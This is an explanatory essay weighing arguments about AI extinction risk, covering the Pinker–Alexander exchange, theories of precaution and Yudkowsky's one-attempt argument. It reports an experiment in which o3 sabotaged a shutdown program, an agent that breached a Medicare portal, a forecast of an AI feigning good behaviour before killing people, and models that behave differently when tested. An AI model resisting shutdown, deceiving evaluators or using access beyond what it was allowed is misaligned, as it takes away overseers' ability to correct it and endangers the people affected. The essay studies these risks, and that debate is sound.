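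The two have since clarified their position more than changed it. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, they stressed that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable. That November they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with people who had forecast an AI takeover. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, but that such a system would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether very capable systems will come soon, and the essay's reassurance applies only if they don't.

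### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

*AI 2027*, the forecast that prompted the joint article, has an ending in which a superintelligent AI cures most diseases, waits until people trust it and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger who co-wrote the forecast, has put the chance of human extinction from AI between one in five and one in three. On September 20, 2026, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, he challenged Pinker to a public debate.

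Pinker declined six days later. He wrote in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) that debates before an audience reward clever put-downs and are a poor way to find the truth. He praised Alexander's integrity and denied having attacked him personally, but stood by his view that most extinction scenarios are preposterous. His first example was the "paperclip maximizer," an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and turns human bodies into raw material. He then listed four arguments against such scenarios and invited a written answer.

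Alexander replied on October 6 in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). He addressed the four arguments in turn, then accused Pinker of writing dishonorably about AI. He had also proposed a debate.

Pinker published his long reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), on November 23. It begins with the extermination scene from *AI 2027* and goes on to cover intelligence, consciousness and the difference between AI safety and AI doom. Four days later, the writer Hollis Robbins judged the debate in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026). Robbins notes that Alexander and Pinker both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it, and interprets their quarrel as a disagreement about what kind of thing AI is.

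### One intelligence or many

Pinker argues that people who expect superintelligence picture intelligence as a single scale running from animals through dull and clever humans to AI and beyond. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it also needs facts about the world, which it can get only by observation and experiment.

Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever the right theory of intelligence is. If each generation improves on the last, one will eventually surpass humans, and nobody has a good reason to think that progress will stop just short of there. He adds that people who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates. AI models that translate better also tend to write better sonnets and make better political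 forecasts.

He also brings up Pinker's record of predictions about AI. In 2022, the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that language models could not reliably count the trophies on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Alexander expected larger models to stop making such mistakes, but Pinker did not. GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023, Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially. Three years later, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

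Pinker was wrong about how far the models would improve, and Alexander's argument doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence. A system could be dangerous if it were much better than people at planning, hacking and biology, even if it couldn't fold laundry. But Pinker's point about experiments still holds. Success in mathematics, which needs no laboratory, is weak evidence of how quickly a machine could invent a drug or a weapon, because cells take the same time to grow however clever the scientist is.

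### Goals and the desire for power

Pinker argues that intelligence is a means of reaching goals and does not supply them. Humans often want to dominate one another because natural selection favored that desire, he says, and engineers have no need to build it into a machine. He mocks the idea that "an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination." Commenters on the Alignment Forum post *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that he misses the argument, because people who worry about AI agree that intelligence and goals are separate.

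They instead fear "instrumental convergence," the tendency of very different goals to require the same means. For example, an AI system told to keep a website running can't do so if someone switches it off, and extra computers would help. A capable system might therefore resist shutdown and collect resources even if it had no desire for power itself.

In 2025, the nonprofit Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of math problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before the model finished them. The model sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the program in 7 of 100.

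The result supports the worry about unfinished tasks, since nobody had asked the model to protect itself. It also gives Pinker some support, because adding one sentence removed most of the problem. A 7 percent failure rate is tolerable in a sandbox but not in a system that controls a country's power grid.

Pinker also replies that AI depends on chips and electricity that humans provide, so people can cut it off. According to Robbins, Alexander expects people to hand that control to the AI themselves. *AI 2027* describes a similar scenario, in which the AI behaves well as long as it needs human help. Pinker's safeguard is real now, but it would weaken if robots ran the factories and power stations.

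### Careful engineers

Pinker trusts engineers not to release a powerful system before they know it is safe. Bridges and airliners are evidence for his view, because modern engineers test both heavily and accept a great deal of regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor add that companies have a commercial reason to be careful, since one with a bad safety record can lose its customers and its license, as Cruise did.

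But aviation became safe after many fatal crashes, and investigators learned something from each one. Engineers also know in advance what load a bridge must carry, whereas AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Nor would a test catch a system that behaves well only because it can detect that it is being tested.

Competition makes this worse. Alexander (2026) notes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that leaders of AI companies have asked for a coordinated slowdown, which suggests that they find it hard to slow down alone. In September 2026, Korman (2026) wrote in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* about an OpenAI agent that had breached a Medicare portal. Korman argues that the breach shows that the real danger from AI is mundane, and that the companies' obsession with a future "machine god" makes this danger worse. The breach is also a case of a leading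 company's system getting in where it should not have. Pinker himself signed a November statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company," according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). His signature is hard to reconcile with much confidence in the engineers.

Probably nobody would give an untested machine control of the universe in a single decision, as the original premise held, but people could hand over control gradually. A company can give an AI agent access to its email this year, its code next year and its bank account the year after, and each step may look reasonable.

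### Odds of extinction

Pinker calls estimates like Alexander's "moods with decimal points." Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, makes a similar complaint about an estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, that AI has a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade. Gold argues that the public mistakes such figures for expert measurements, even though nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a track record of predicting one.

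Alexander could point out that others share his figure. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers that he cites, more than half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10 percent or higher. The survey shows that the worry is common among experts, but not that they can estimate the chance, just as agreement among 1,580 doctors wouldn't tell you when a new disease will appear.

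Pinker has a more specific objection to how people arrive at the numbers. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes, he describes a chain of abstract reasoning with "one dubious assumption after another." Suppose extinction requires five things to happen, each made possible by the one before. Someone who gives each step an 80 percent chance gets

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33 percent

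and someone who gives each step 50 percent gets about 3 percent. A moderate difference of opinion about each step has changed the answer tenfold. A chain also leaves out other routes to the same disaster, which would push the total up.

Governments have to decide how much to spend on prevention whether or not anyone puts a number on the risk, and anyone who calls the scenarios preposterous is already implying that the chance is very small. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who has joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute, reasons in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. That calculation works only if the risk is at least 0.1 percent. A rough number can therefore show what an argument depends on, even when it is worthless as a measurement. It matters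 enormously whether the risk is 20 percent or one in a million, even if the difference between 20 and 33 percent probably means nothing.

In his September letter, Pinker suggested that people bet on predictions they can check. Nobody could collect on a bet that AI will cause extinction, but forecasters can bet on the steps that would lead up to it. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that score in July 2025.

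### The speed of AI in late 2026

That miss was part of a pattern. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon," which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested, and they are getting better at work that is hard to score.

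The philosopher Dan Williams sympathizes with the skeptics, but in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) he argues that the evidence limits what they can say. In his view, they can dispute how fast and how far AI will go but not the direction, and they must allow that the people predicting superintelligence could be right. That November, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude, the company's AI model, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

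Pinker's doubts about continued improvement have held up worst. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds up better because it depends mainly on slow adoption, and METR mostly measures software tasks. A model that succeeds half the time on a 27-hour programming job is very useful to a programmer who can check the result, but no hospital would let a model with that failure rate run an intensive care unit.

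Even when adoption is slow, faster invention does leave less time to prepare. Suppose a government agency takes two years to write a rule. From 2019, the length of tasks AI could handle doubled about every seven months. At that pace, AI would handle tasks about 11 times as long by the time the agency finished. If the length doubled every 3.6 months, the tasks would be about 100 times as long. The agency may still have decades before AI reaches every clinic, but it will be writing rules for systems that developers have long since replaced.

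Adoption is also fast in some of the places that matter most. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as it works, without waiting for customers or regulators. Williams reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, probably in large part because AI is helping with the research. Criminals can also use AI without waiting for safety approval, and AI systems found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws first. This works for a browser that updates automatically, but less well for an old hospital computer that nobody has patched in years.

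So slow adoption is still a good reason to expect that the effects on most jobs and public services will be gradual enough to manage. It protects much less against dangers that arise inside an AI laboratory or from a few people misusing a model, since neither depends on widespread adoption.

### Whether talk of doom breeds fatalism

Pinker thinks that warnings of extinction do harm even when they are well meant. In *Enlightenment Now* he argues that people who believe humanity is finished will see no point in making sacrifices for the future. He cites Randle and Eckersley (2015), *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*, which surveyed people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. A quarter of them put the chance of humans being wiped out within a century at 50 percent or more. About half agreed that the future looks so grim that "we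 have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love."

However, almost 80 percent of the same people agreed that "we need to transform our worldview and way of life" to create a better future. Many must have agreed with both statements, so a person can be gloomy and still want to act. The survey also did not test the effect of warnings, because it asked everyone for their opinions only once and did not compare people who had heard a warning with people who had not.

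Experiments are better evidence, and they mostly go against Pinker. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined results from more than 27,000 people and found that frightening messages moved attitudes and behavior in the intended direction, with no sign of a backlash. But most of those messages concerned personal dangers that people can reduce on their own, such as smoking, and hardly anyone can do much about AI alone. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports experiments on AI itself, with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. People who read such narratives worried more about catastrophe and no less about bias or misinformation. This is evidence against the idea that talk of doom crowds out the public's ordinary concerns, but Korman's complaint is about what AI companies do, which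 the experiments did not test.

Gowers describes how the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced, right after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026, that he would give up mathematical research to work on AI safety, partly because he feared extinction. Others may have given up research quietly, without anyone writing a blog post about it.

Pinker also objects that alarm uses up money and attention. Freitas-Groff (2018), in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, answers that this assumes what it needs to prove, since the spending is a waste only if the risk is not serious. The same goes for distress, since bad news can be worth telling even when it harms the people who hear it. Doctors who give bad news can still choose how to tell it, and in the studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, frightening messages worked better when they included a statement that people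 could do something about the danger.

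## The case for precaution

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought people should give gloomy forecasts more weight than cheerful ones whenever humanity itself is at stake, whereas Pinker thinks gloomy forecasts do harm. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, Jonas argued that technology had given people the power to end human life or change it beyond recognition. Older ethics mostly concerned how people treat those around them and had no rule for such a power.

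Jonas gave several reasons for listening to the bad prophecy first. Evolution can tolerate many failures because its steps are small, but technology takes giant steps and can't. A technology also gathers momentum, so people are freer to refuse it at the start than later. His main reason was that, although almost every action puts other people at some risk, nobody may gamble everything those people have just to make life better. He reasoned that humanity can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil, so he allowed such a gamble only to prevent a supreme evil.

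By this rule, an AI company that saw a real chance of extinction couldn't justify the risk by pointing to future cures. But an accelerationist can use Jonas's exception. If stagnation would leave humanity helpless against an asteroid, as Verdon argues, then there are two prophecies of doom, and people would have to compare their odds because the rule gives no way to choose between them.

Giving extra weight to bad news may also distort people's picture of the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* presents this objection along with a reply that separates what people believe from what they do. A homeowner keeps a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone burns the toast, without believing each time that the house is on fire. Scientists try hard not to report effects that don't exist, because later research will build on their findings. A regulator may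 have more reason to fear the opposite mistake of declaring a dangerous product safe.

### Accidents that nobody plans for

The sociologist Charles Perrow tried to explain why even careful engineers have disasters. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) opens with someone who misses a job interview after a series of mishaps. A housemate leaves the glass coffeepot on a lit stove, and it cracks. Making coffee another way takes time, and in the rush the person locks their keys inside. They have lent the spare they usually hide to a friend. The neighbor's car is out of order. A labor dispute has stopped the buses, so every taxi is busy.

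None of these failures matters much by itself, and nearly every one had a backup. But the dispute removed two backups at once, and nobody would think to plan for both the dispute and a cracked coffeepot.

Perrow thought that complexity and tight coupling together make such accidents unavoidable. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not intend and the operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, leaving little chance to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people usually have time to correct mistakes. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

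Testing cannot rule out unexpected interactions between parts, because there are too many combinations. A machine with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs that might interact and about 166 million groups of three. Adding a safety device creates more possible interactions, because the device is itself another part. These systems are also hard to manage, since complexity requires operators who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict orders that everyone follows at once. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but could keep aviation and chemical plants and improve them.

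Optimists can point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where researchers at Berkeley found that constant training, generous backups and a habit of reporting mistakes kept serious accidents very rare. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, because a long safe record doesn't rule out an inevitable accident that hasn't happened yet. Still, those crews had years of practice with equipment that changed slowly, while AI developers replace their models every few months. Perrow's analysis suggests that developers should loosen the coupling, for example by delaying any transfer of money that an AI agent decides to make. They should also avoid using one copy of a model to check another, since both may make the same mistake.

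### Harms that nobody can insure

The sociologist Ulrich Beck published *Risk Society* in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl disaster. *A Farewell to Residual Risk?* (Kersten, 2012) explains that Beck thought industrial societies accept danger under an unwritten "risk contract." A factory owner may run a dangerous machine if it has guards and someone compensates the workers it injures. The contract fails when a technology could do harm that nobody can control or compensate for. A society that lives with such technologies is a risk society.

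Insurance can cover losses only if enough people are left to pay for them. If 100 out of 100,000 houses burn down each year, every owner can pay a thousandth of the price of a house, which is enough to compensate those whose houses burned. A global catastrophe might leave nobody to pay.

According to Bobbert (2025), in *Environmental damage, climate change and the precautionary principle from an ethical perspective*, Beck also observed that people respond to risks as the media present them. An optimist can use this against him, since fears that depend on news coverage are a poor guide to danger. No one could compensate for famine or smallpox either, and they killed far more people than reactors have. But companies decide to build AI systems, whereas nobody decided to create smallpox, so it is fair to ask who agreed to the risk. Beck's view implies that an AI developer should carry insurance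 for the harm its models might do. If no insurer will cover the worst case, the public bears that part of the risk and should have a say in whether to accept it. However, an insurer might refuse only because the technology is too new to price.

### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can easily change it but can't yet see what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was an early British commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from unpaved roads, at a time when nobody foresaw cities built around driving.

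Opponents of regulation can use the first half of this dilemma, that a technology's harms are hard to predict early on. A government that had regulated cars early, for example, would have passed strict laws about dust. Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct and to keep alternatives available, rather than rely on better forecasts. This is close to Wildavsky's advice to try new things on a small scale.

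An AI developer can follow this advice by making it easy for customers to switch a model off or replace it, and a hospital can follow it by keeping staff who can do the work without the model. The advice is harder to apply to open models. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, saves users from depending on one company, but nobody can recall the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous.

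### Where the precautionary principle came from

These thinkers wrote while governments were turning precaution into law. The German term, *Vorsorgeprinzip*, comes from a word for making provision in advance. *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle* (O'Riordan and Cameron, 1994) repeats a claim that the idea grew out of German social and legal thought in the 1930s, when it meant something like good household management. Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*, says it entered legislation through the clean-air laws of the 1960s and 1970s. Bobbert cites the West German government's 1971 environmental program, under which policy should prevent damage and not merely react to it, and a 1974 law on air pollution and other emissions.

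The idea then spread abroad:

- In 1982, the United Nations World Charter for Nature stated that activities should not proceed when people do not fully understand their potential harm.
- In 1987, governments around the North Sea agreed that they might need to limit the most dangerous pollutants before scientists had proved a causal link.
- In 1992, the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development adopted a "precautionary approach," and the Maastricht Treaty made precaution a basis of European environmental policy.
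- In 2000, the European Commission issued guidelines under which precautions must be proportionate, take account of costs and benefits, and change when new evidence arrives.

In 2001, a European review of ignored early warnings, including those about asbestos, strengthened the case for acting sooner.

Andreessen gives the principle a different origin, writing that it "was invented to prevent the large-scale deployment of civilian nuclear power." Nuclear power did help to shape it, but not in the way he describes. Winter (2013), in *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany*, identifies West Germany's Atomic Energy Act of 1959 as the first German law to require precaution in this sense. Until then, the authorities could act only against a "danger," which meant they had to know enough to predict significant damage with high probability. The new act, which listed the promotion of nuclear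 power among its aims, required operators to take whatever precautions the state of science and technology made necessary, even where knowledge was poor or an accident unlikely.

Companies then built 32 commercial reactors under the act. At their peak in 1999, the reactors supplied 30.7 percent of Germany's electricity. Courts dismissed most of the lawsuits against the reactors. In one case, a farmer living within a mile of a planned reactor at Kalkar challenged its license. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the licensing law and accepted that some "residual risk" would always remain. The judges reasoned that demanding absolute safety would rule out every technology.

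In Germany, precaution began as a condition for building reactors. Opponents later used safety rules to obstruct them. State governments that wanted to end nuclear power asked operators for exhaustive paperwork, and the Kalkar reactor never ran because the state government refused the final license. In 2002 and 2011, Germany passed laws to close its reactors, but Winter attributes those decisions mainly to public protest, party politics and accidents abroad. Reactor building also stalled in the United States, which by 2003 had not officially adopted the precautionary principle as a general basis for regulation.

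Andreessen would have a stronger case if he criticized the precautionary principle's effects. A newsletter from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that strict precaution did more harm than it prevented when Germany gave up nuclear power and when Sri Lanka banned farm chemicals and then ran short of food.

### Weak and strong versions

Andreessen also writes that the principle would have prevented nearly all progress since people first used fire. Whether that is true depends on the version of the principle. The Rio Declaration is the standard example of a weak version. The best-known strong version is the statement written by scientists, lawyers and environmentalists who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998.

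| | Weak (Rio, 1992) | Strong (Wingspread, 1998) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A threat of serious or irreversible damage | Any threat of harm to health or the environment |
| What it requires | Nobody may use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone protection | People should take precautions despite the uncertainty |
| Limit on cost | The measures must be cost-effective | None stated |
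| Burden of proof | Not stated | On whoever proposes the activity |

The weak version would not have stopped anyone from lighting a fire. It leaves governments free to decide that a precaution costs too much. Some critics call it empty for that reason, but it does rule out an argument that tobacco companies made for years, that nobody should act before the proof was complete.

The strong version is more demanding, but it need not require certainty that a technology is safe. Its defenders usually want whoever proposes the technology to show that it meets an agreed safety standard, as drug companies do. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, values the principle because it requires firms to research the dangers of their own products. The economist Quiggin (2023), replying to Andreessen, notes that most people want such a rule for new medicines but hardly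 anyone wants it for new restaurant menus. A compromise would divide the burden of proof. Critics of an AI model would first have to show a plausible way it could cause serious harm, and the developer would then have to produce test results on that danger before releasing the model.

### The objection that precaution forbids everything

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the most influential objection to the strong version, which is that it "leads in no direction at all." Suppose an AI system can design vaccines but could also help someone design a virus. The strong version forbids releasing the system because of the risk to health, but it also forbids withholding it, because the next pandemic may arrive before the vaccine.

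If this is right, people who think the principle guides them must be looking at only some of the risks. Sunstein suggests that they mind losses more than missed gains, and that they tend to see nature as benign and new technology as the source of danger. They also neglect the side effects of regulation.

Defenders reply that he attacks a version few people hold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that his argument assumes that any risk at all triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Most versions require a severe threat, and in many real cases one of those risks is much larger than the other. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds a consistency test: a precaution is acceptable only if the version of the principle used to justify it does not also forbid it. Requiring developers to test whether their models can help with biological weapons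 should pass. Creating a world government with the power to stop all AI research might fail if it carried its own risk of permanent tyranny.

### Catastrophe and irreversible harm

Many defenders limit the precautionary principle to catastrophes whose probability nobody knows. Their usual rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin gives absurd results if applied to every decision. Suppose a cautious option yields 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly, while a bold one yields 15 or 5. Maximin favors the cautious option because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5. But if things go well 99 percent of the time, the bold option is worth 14.9 on average and the cautious one 6.99.

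The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore accepts maximin only under four conditions:

1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence.
2. The people deciding care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options it rules out could have unacceptable results.
4. The threats are realistic.

Extinction is clearly unacceptable, and estimates of its probability are very unreliable. Pinker would deny that the threat from AI is realistic. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet, because a patient with an incurable disease cares a great deal about what AI might add to medicine. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which mentions AI, similarly objects that avoiding the worst case can be a mistake if it means giving up large benefits or possible "miracles."

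German judges took another approach to severe harm in the Kalkar case, holding that the tolerable probability of an accident must fall as the possible damage grows. Engineers commonly aimed for less than about one very severe accident per million years of operating a reactor. The court set no formula, but suppose that such an accident would kill 10,000 people and that the tolerable probability falls in exact proportion to the deaths. The limit for a machine that could kill all 8 billion people would then be one chance in 800 billion a year. No one, including an AI developer, could demonstrate a risk that low. The standard is workable only if those who allege a danger first have to show that it is credible. In 2010, the same court turned away a complaint that experiments at CERN, the European physics laboratory, might destroy the Earth, because the complainant had not given a sound enough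 reason to expect it.

Sunstein himself accepts special rules for extreme cases. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposes that regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size should buy an "option," paying now to keep the power to prevent the harm later. This is a practical answer to Collingridge's dilemma. A $1 billion mechanism for halting a dangerous AI system is worth building if using it would prevent $100 billion in damage and the chance of needing it is above 1 percent. A developer could apply the same reasoning by working out how to shut down its agents before giving them control of anything important.

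### Who gains from the machines

Technology can do harm even when it works as its owner intends. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology often enriches the people who control it and leaves others no better off. The cotton gin made American cotton far more profitable, and planters responded by expanding slavery. In the early decades of Britain's Industrial Revolution, output grew quickly while most workers' wages hardly rose and their hours got longer. Wages grew later, when new industries needed more workers and those workers had unions and votes.

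Andreessen answers that markets pay people according to their marginal productivity, the amount that one more worker adds. He argues that technology raises wages because it raises productivity, and he thinks 300 years of history prove it. Acemoglu and Johnson reply that average productivity can rise while marginal productivity does not. Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 chairs a day, and new machines let 10 workers make the same number. The average rises from 10 chairs to 100. But if the machines set the pace, an eleventh worker adds no chairs, so the owner has no reason to hire one.

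Andreessen also relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is worse at everything. This is a good reason to expect that people will still find some work alongside capable machines, but it does not guarantee that the work will pay enough to live on. He is right that wages eventually rose a great deal. Acemoglu and Johnson agree, but they credit workers' bargaining power as well as the machines. If AI could replace most workers, a strike would no longer be much of a threat. Acemoglu and Johnson want developers to build tools that help nurses, teachers and electricians do more, instead of tools that mainly replace or monitor them.

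In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace companies' desire for general AI to a group of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. They argue that these movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to breed better human beings, and that dreams of utopia distract people from present harms such as the exploitation of workers who label data. Fisher and Severini contrast this with Andreessen's charge that AI pessimists are "naive ideologues" or executives who want regulation to protect them from startups.

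Neither charge shows that the other side is wrong. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics," also pioneered the statistical idea of correlation, which is still valid. The bundle also groups people who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible with people who want to stop it. Money and scientific curiosity could explain much of the pursuit of general AI without any shared ideology.

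Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on anyone's motives. They argue that a system meant to do everything has no defined set of conditions to test it under, so developers should build systems for specific, well-defined tasks instead. An optimist can reply that ordinary computers are general machines too, and that a hospital can test a general model on the one job it needs done. But the developer releases the same model to millions of people and can't test every job they will give it.

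## Supporters of technology who make an exception for AI

Gebru and Torres trace the pursuit of general AI partly to transhumanism, but some of the fiercest opponents of that pursuit are also transhumanists. They think advanced AI could kill everyone, yet they support nuclear power, genetic engineering and economic growth, and complain about overcautious regulators much as Andreessen does.

### Roots in transhumanism

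Nick Bostrom helped found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and in 2002 he published the paper that introduced the term "existential risk." Both interests follow from the belief that technology could transform human life. If people might one day live for centuries and settle other planets, extinction would destroy far more than the present world.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that giving up new technology forever would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity could then never fulfill its potential. Yet he puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10, compared with 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, though both figures are rough personal judgments.

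Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build superintelligence as soon as possible. He later concluded that such a machine would not be kind to people by default, and the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, opposes its original goal. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a hostile account of the movement, lists some of his failed predictions. In 1996 he expected computers to overtake human intelligence in 2021, and he once thought nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010. These errors are a good reason to distrust any date he gives, but his main argument about AI does not depend on a date.

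Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On the book's website, in *Are you anti-technology?*, they say they champion nuclear energy, the enhancement of human intelligence and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. They even approve of London's decision to industrialize by burning coal, although the smoke gave many people lung cancer. They make an exception for AI because they think people may risk their own lives, and sometimes the lives of bystanders, but not the whole species, least of all when the odds are terrible.

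The case for treating AI differently from coal depends on whether people could recover from a failure. London survived its mistake with coal smoke and later cleaned its air. Consent doesn't distinguish the two technologies, because Londoners never agreed to breathe the smoke.

### Why AI might allow no second attempt

The argument has four steps:

1. People made earlier technologies safe largely by trial and error, which works only if they survive the errors.
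2. An AI system much more capable than its makers could prevent them from correcting it.
3. Developers can safely experiment only on systems too weak to do that, and a stronger system may behave differently.
4. So the good record of other technologies is little reason to expect that developers will succeed with this one.

Even Wildavsky accepted that limit on trial and error, but within it the method can work very well. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives the example of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet. Several Comets crashed soon after the aircraft entered service in 1952, customers stopped buying it, and other manufacturers learned to build safer jets. But Nielsen, a physicist, adds that the errors must also be visible. Early refrigerators sometimes leaked ammonia and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons.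 These were much safer in a kitchen, but scientists took decades to find out that they were destroying the ozone layer.

The step about correction is more disputed. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, illustrates it with the Viking 1 lander on Mars. In November 1982, engineers sent the lander a software update to protect its aging battery. The update mistakenly overwrote the program that pointed its antenna, so the engineers could no longer send updates to fix that mistake or any other. An AI system's off switch is also a way to fix mistakes, and a system that outwitted its makers might disable it on purpose.

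Soares argues that an AI could develop drives its developers never intended. They grow a model from data instead of writing its behavior line by line, so they can't simply find an unwanted drive and delete it. He compares training to evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who had more children, and a taste for sugar and fat once helped them stay healthy, but their descendants invented birth control and junk food. In the same way, a model that behaves helpfully in training might pursue something else once it has more options.

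The computer scientist Scott Aaronson read a draft of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and it helped to convince him that governments should be more cautious about AI. But he suspects that one scenario, in which an AI releases tiny self-copying machines that consume the surface of the Earth within days, overlooks practical bottlenecks. If he is right, people would have more time to notice an attack and respond.

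A reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked whether an AI would face the same problem in reverse, since it would never have taken over a planet before and might fail on its first attempt. It could well fail, but that would not necessarily prevent another attempt, especially if companies kept building similar systems. Another reader noted that many failures would not involve a bid for power. A model that cheats on its tasks or misunderstands them can do a lot of damage, but people can still switch it off. The danger this step adds therefore depends on how many faulty systems would resist correction.

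### What weaker systems can teach

Yudkowsky expects that testing an AI won't reproduce all the conditions it will later face. Watching how someone handles ten dollars, he writes, doesn't tell you whether to trust them with a billion. NASA had a similar difficulty with its Mars Observer spacecraft. Controllers lost contact with it in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel vapors had slowly leaked through a valve during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had tested the spacecraft and understood the physics, but no test on Earth reproduced the 11 months it spent in space.

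Paul Christiano complained in 2022 that Yudkowsky often confuses the claim that people must succeed at the first critical attempt with the claim that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments. Another researcher, Sam Marks, argued that models may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve their methods. In a 2026 essay, Yudkowsky says that earlier experiments help, but he doubts that they help enough.

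An invented example shows how much turns on this. Suppose a new system has a 50 percent chance of containing a fatal flaw, and developers catch and fix 90 percent of the flaws that also appear in weaker systems. If every flaw appears in weaker systems, the chance of releasing a fatal one falls to 5 percent:

0.5 × (1 − 0.9) = 5 percent

If only half of the flaws do, the chance is much higher:

0.5 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.9) = 27.5 percent

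Nobody knows the real share. One success also wouldn't end the problem, because companies would keep building systems. If each of 100 powerful systems had an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63 percent. Early successes might lower the later risks, for example if safe systems helped people check new ones.

Having only one attempt doesn't make a project likely to fail. One critic pointed out that each side in a war may have only one chance, and one side often wins. Viking 1, Yudkowsky's own example, landed safely on its first attempt and worked for six years, though NASA had planned for only 90 days. Yudkowsky would answer that NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft far better than AI developers understand their models. This is his strongest point, and research into how models work internally could weaken it.

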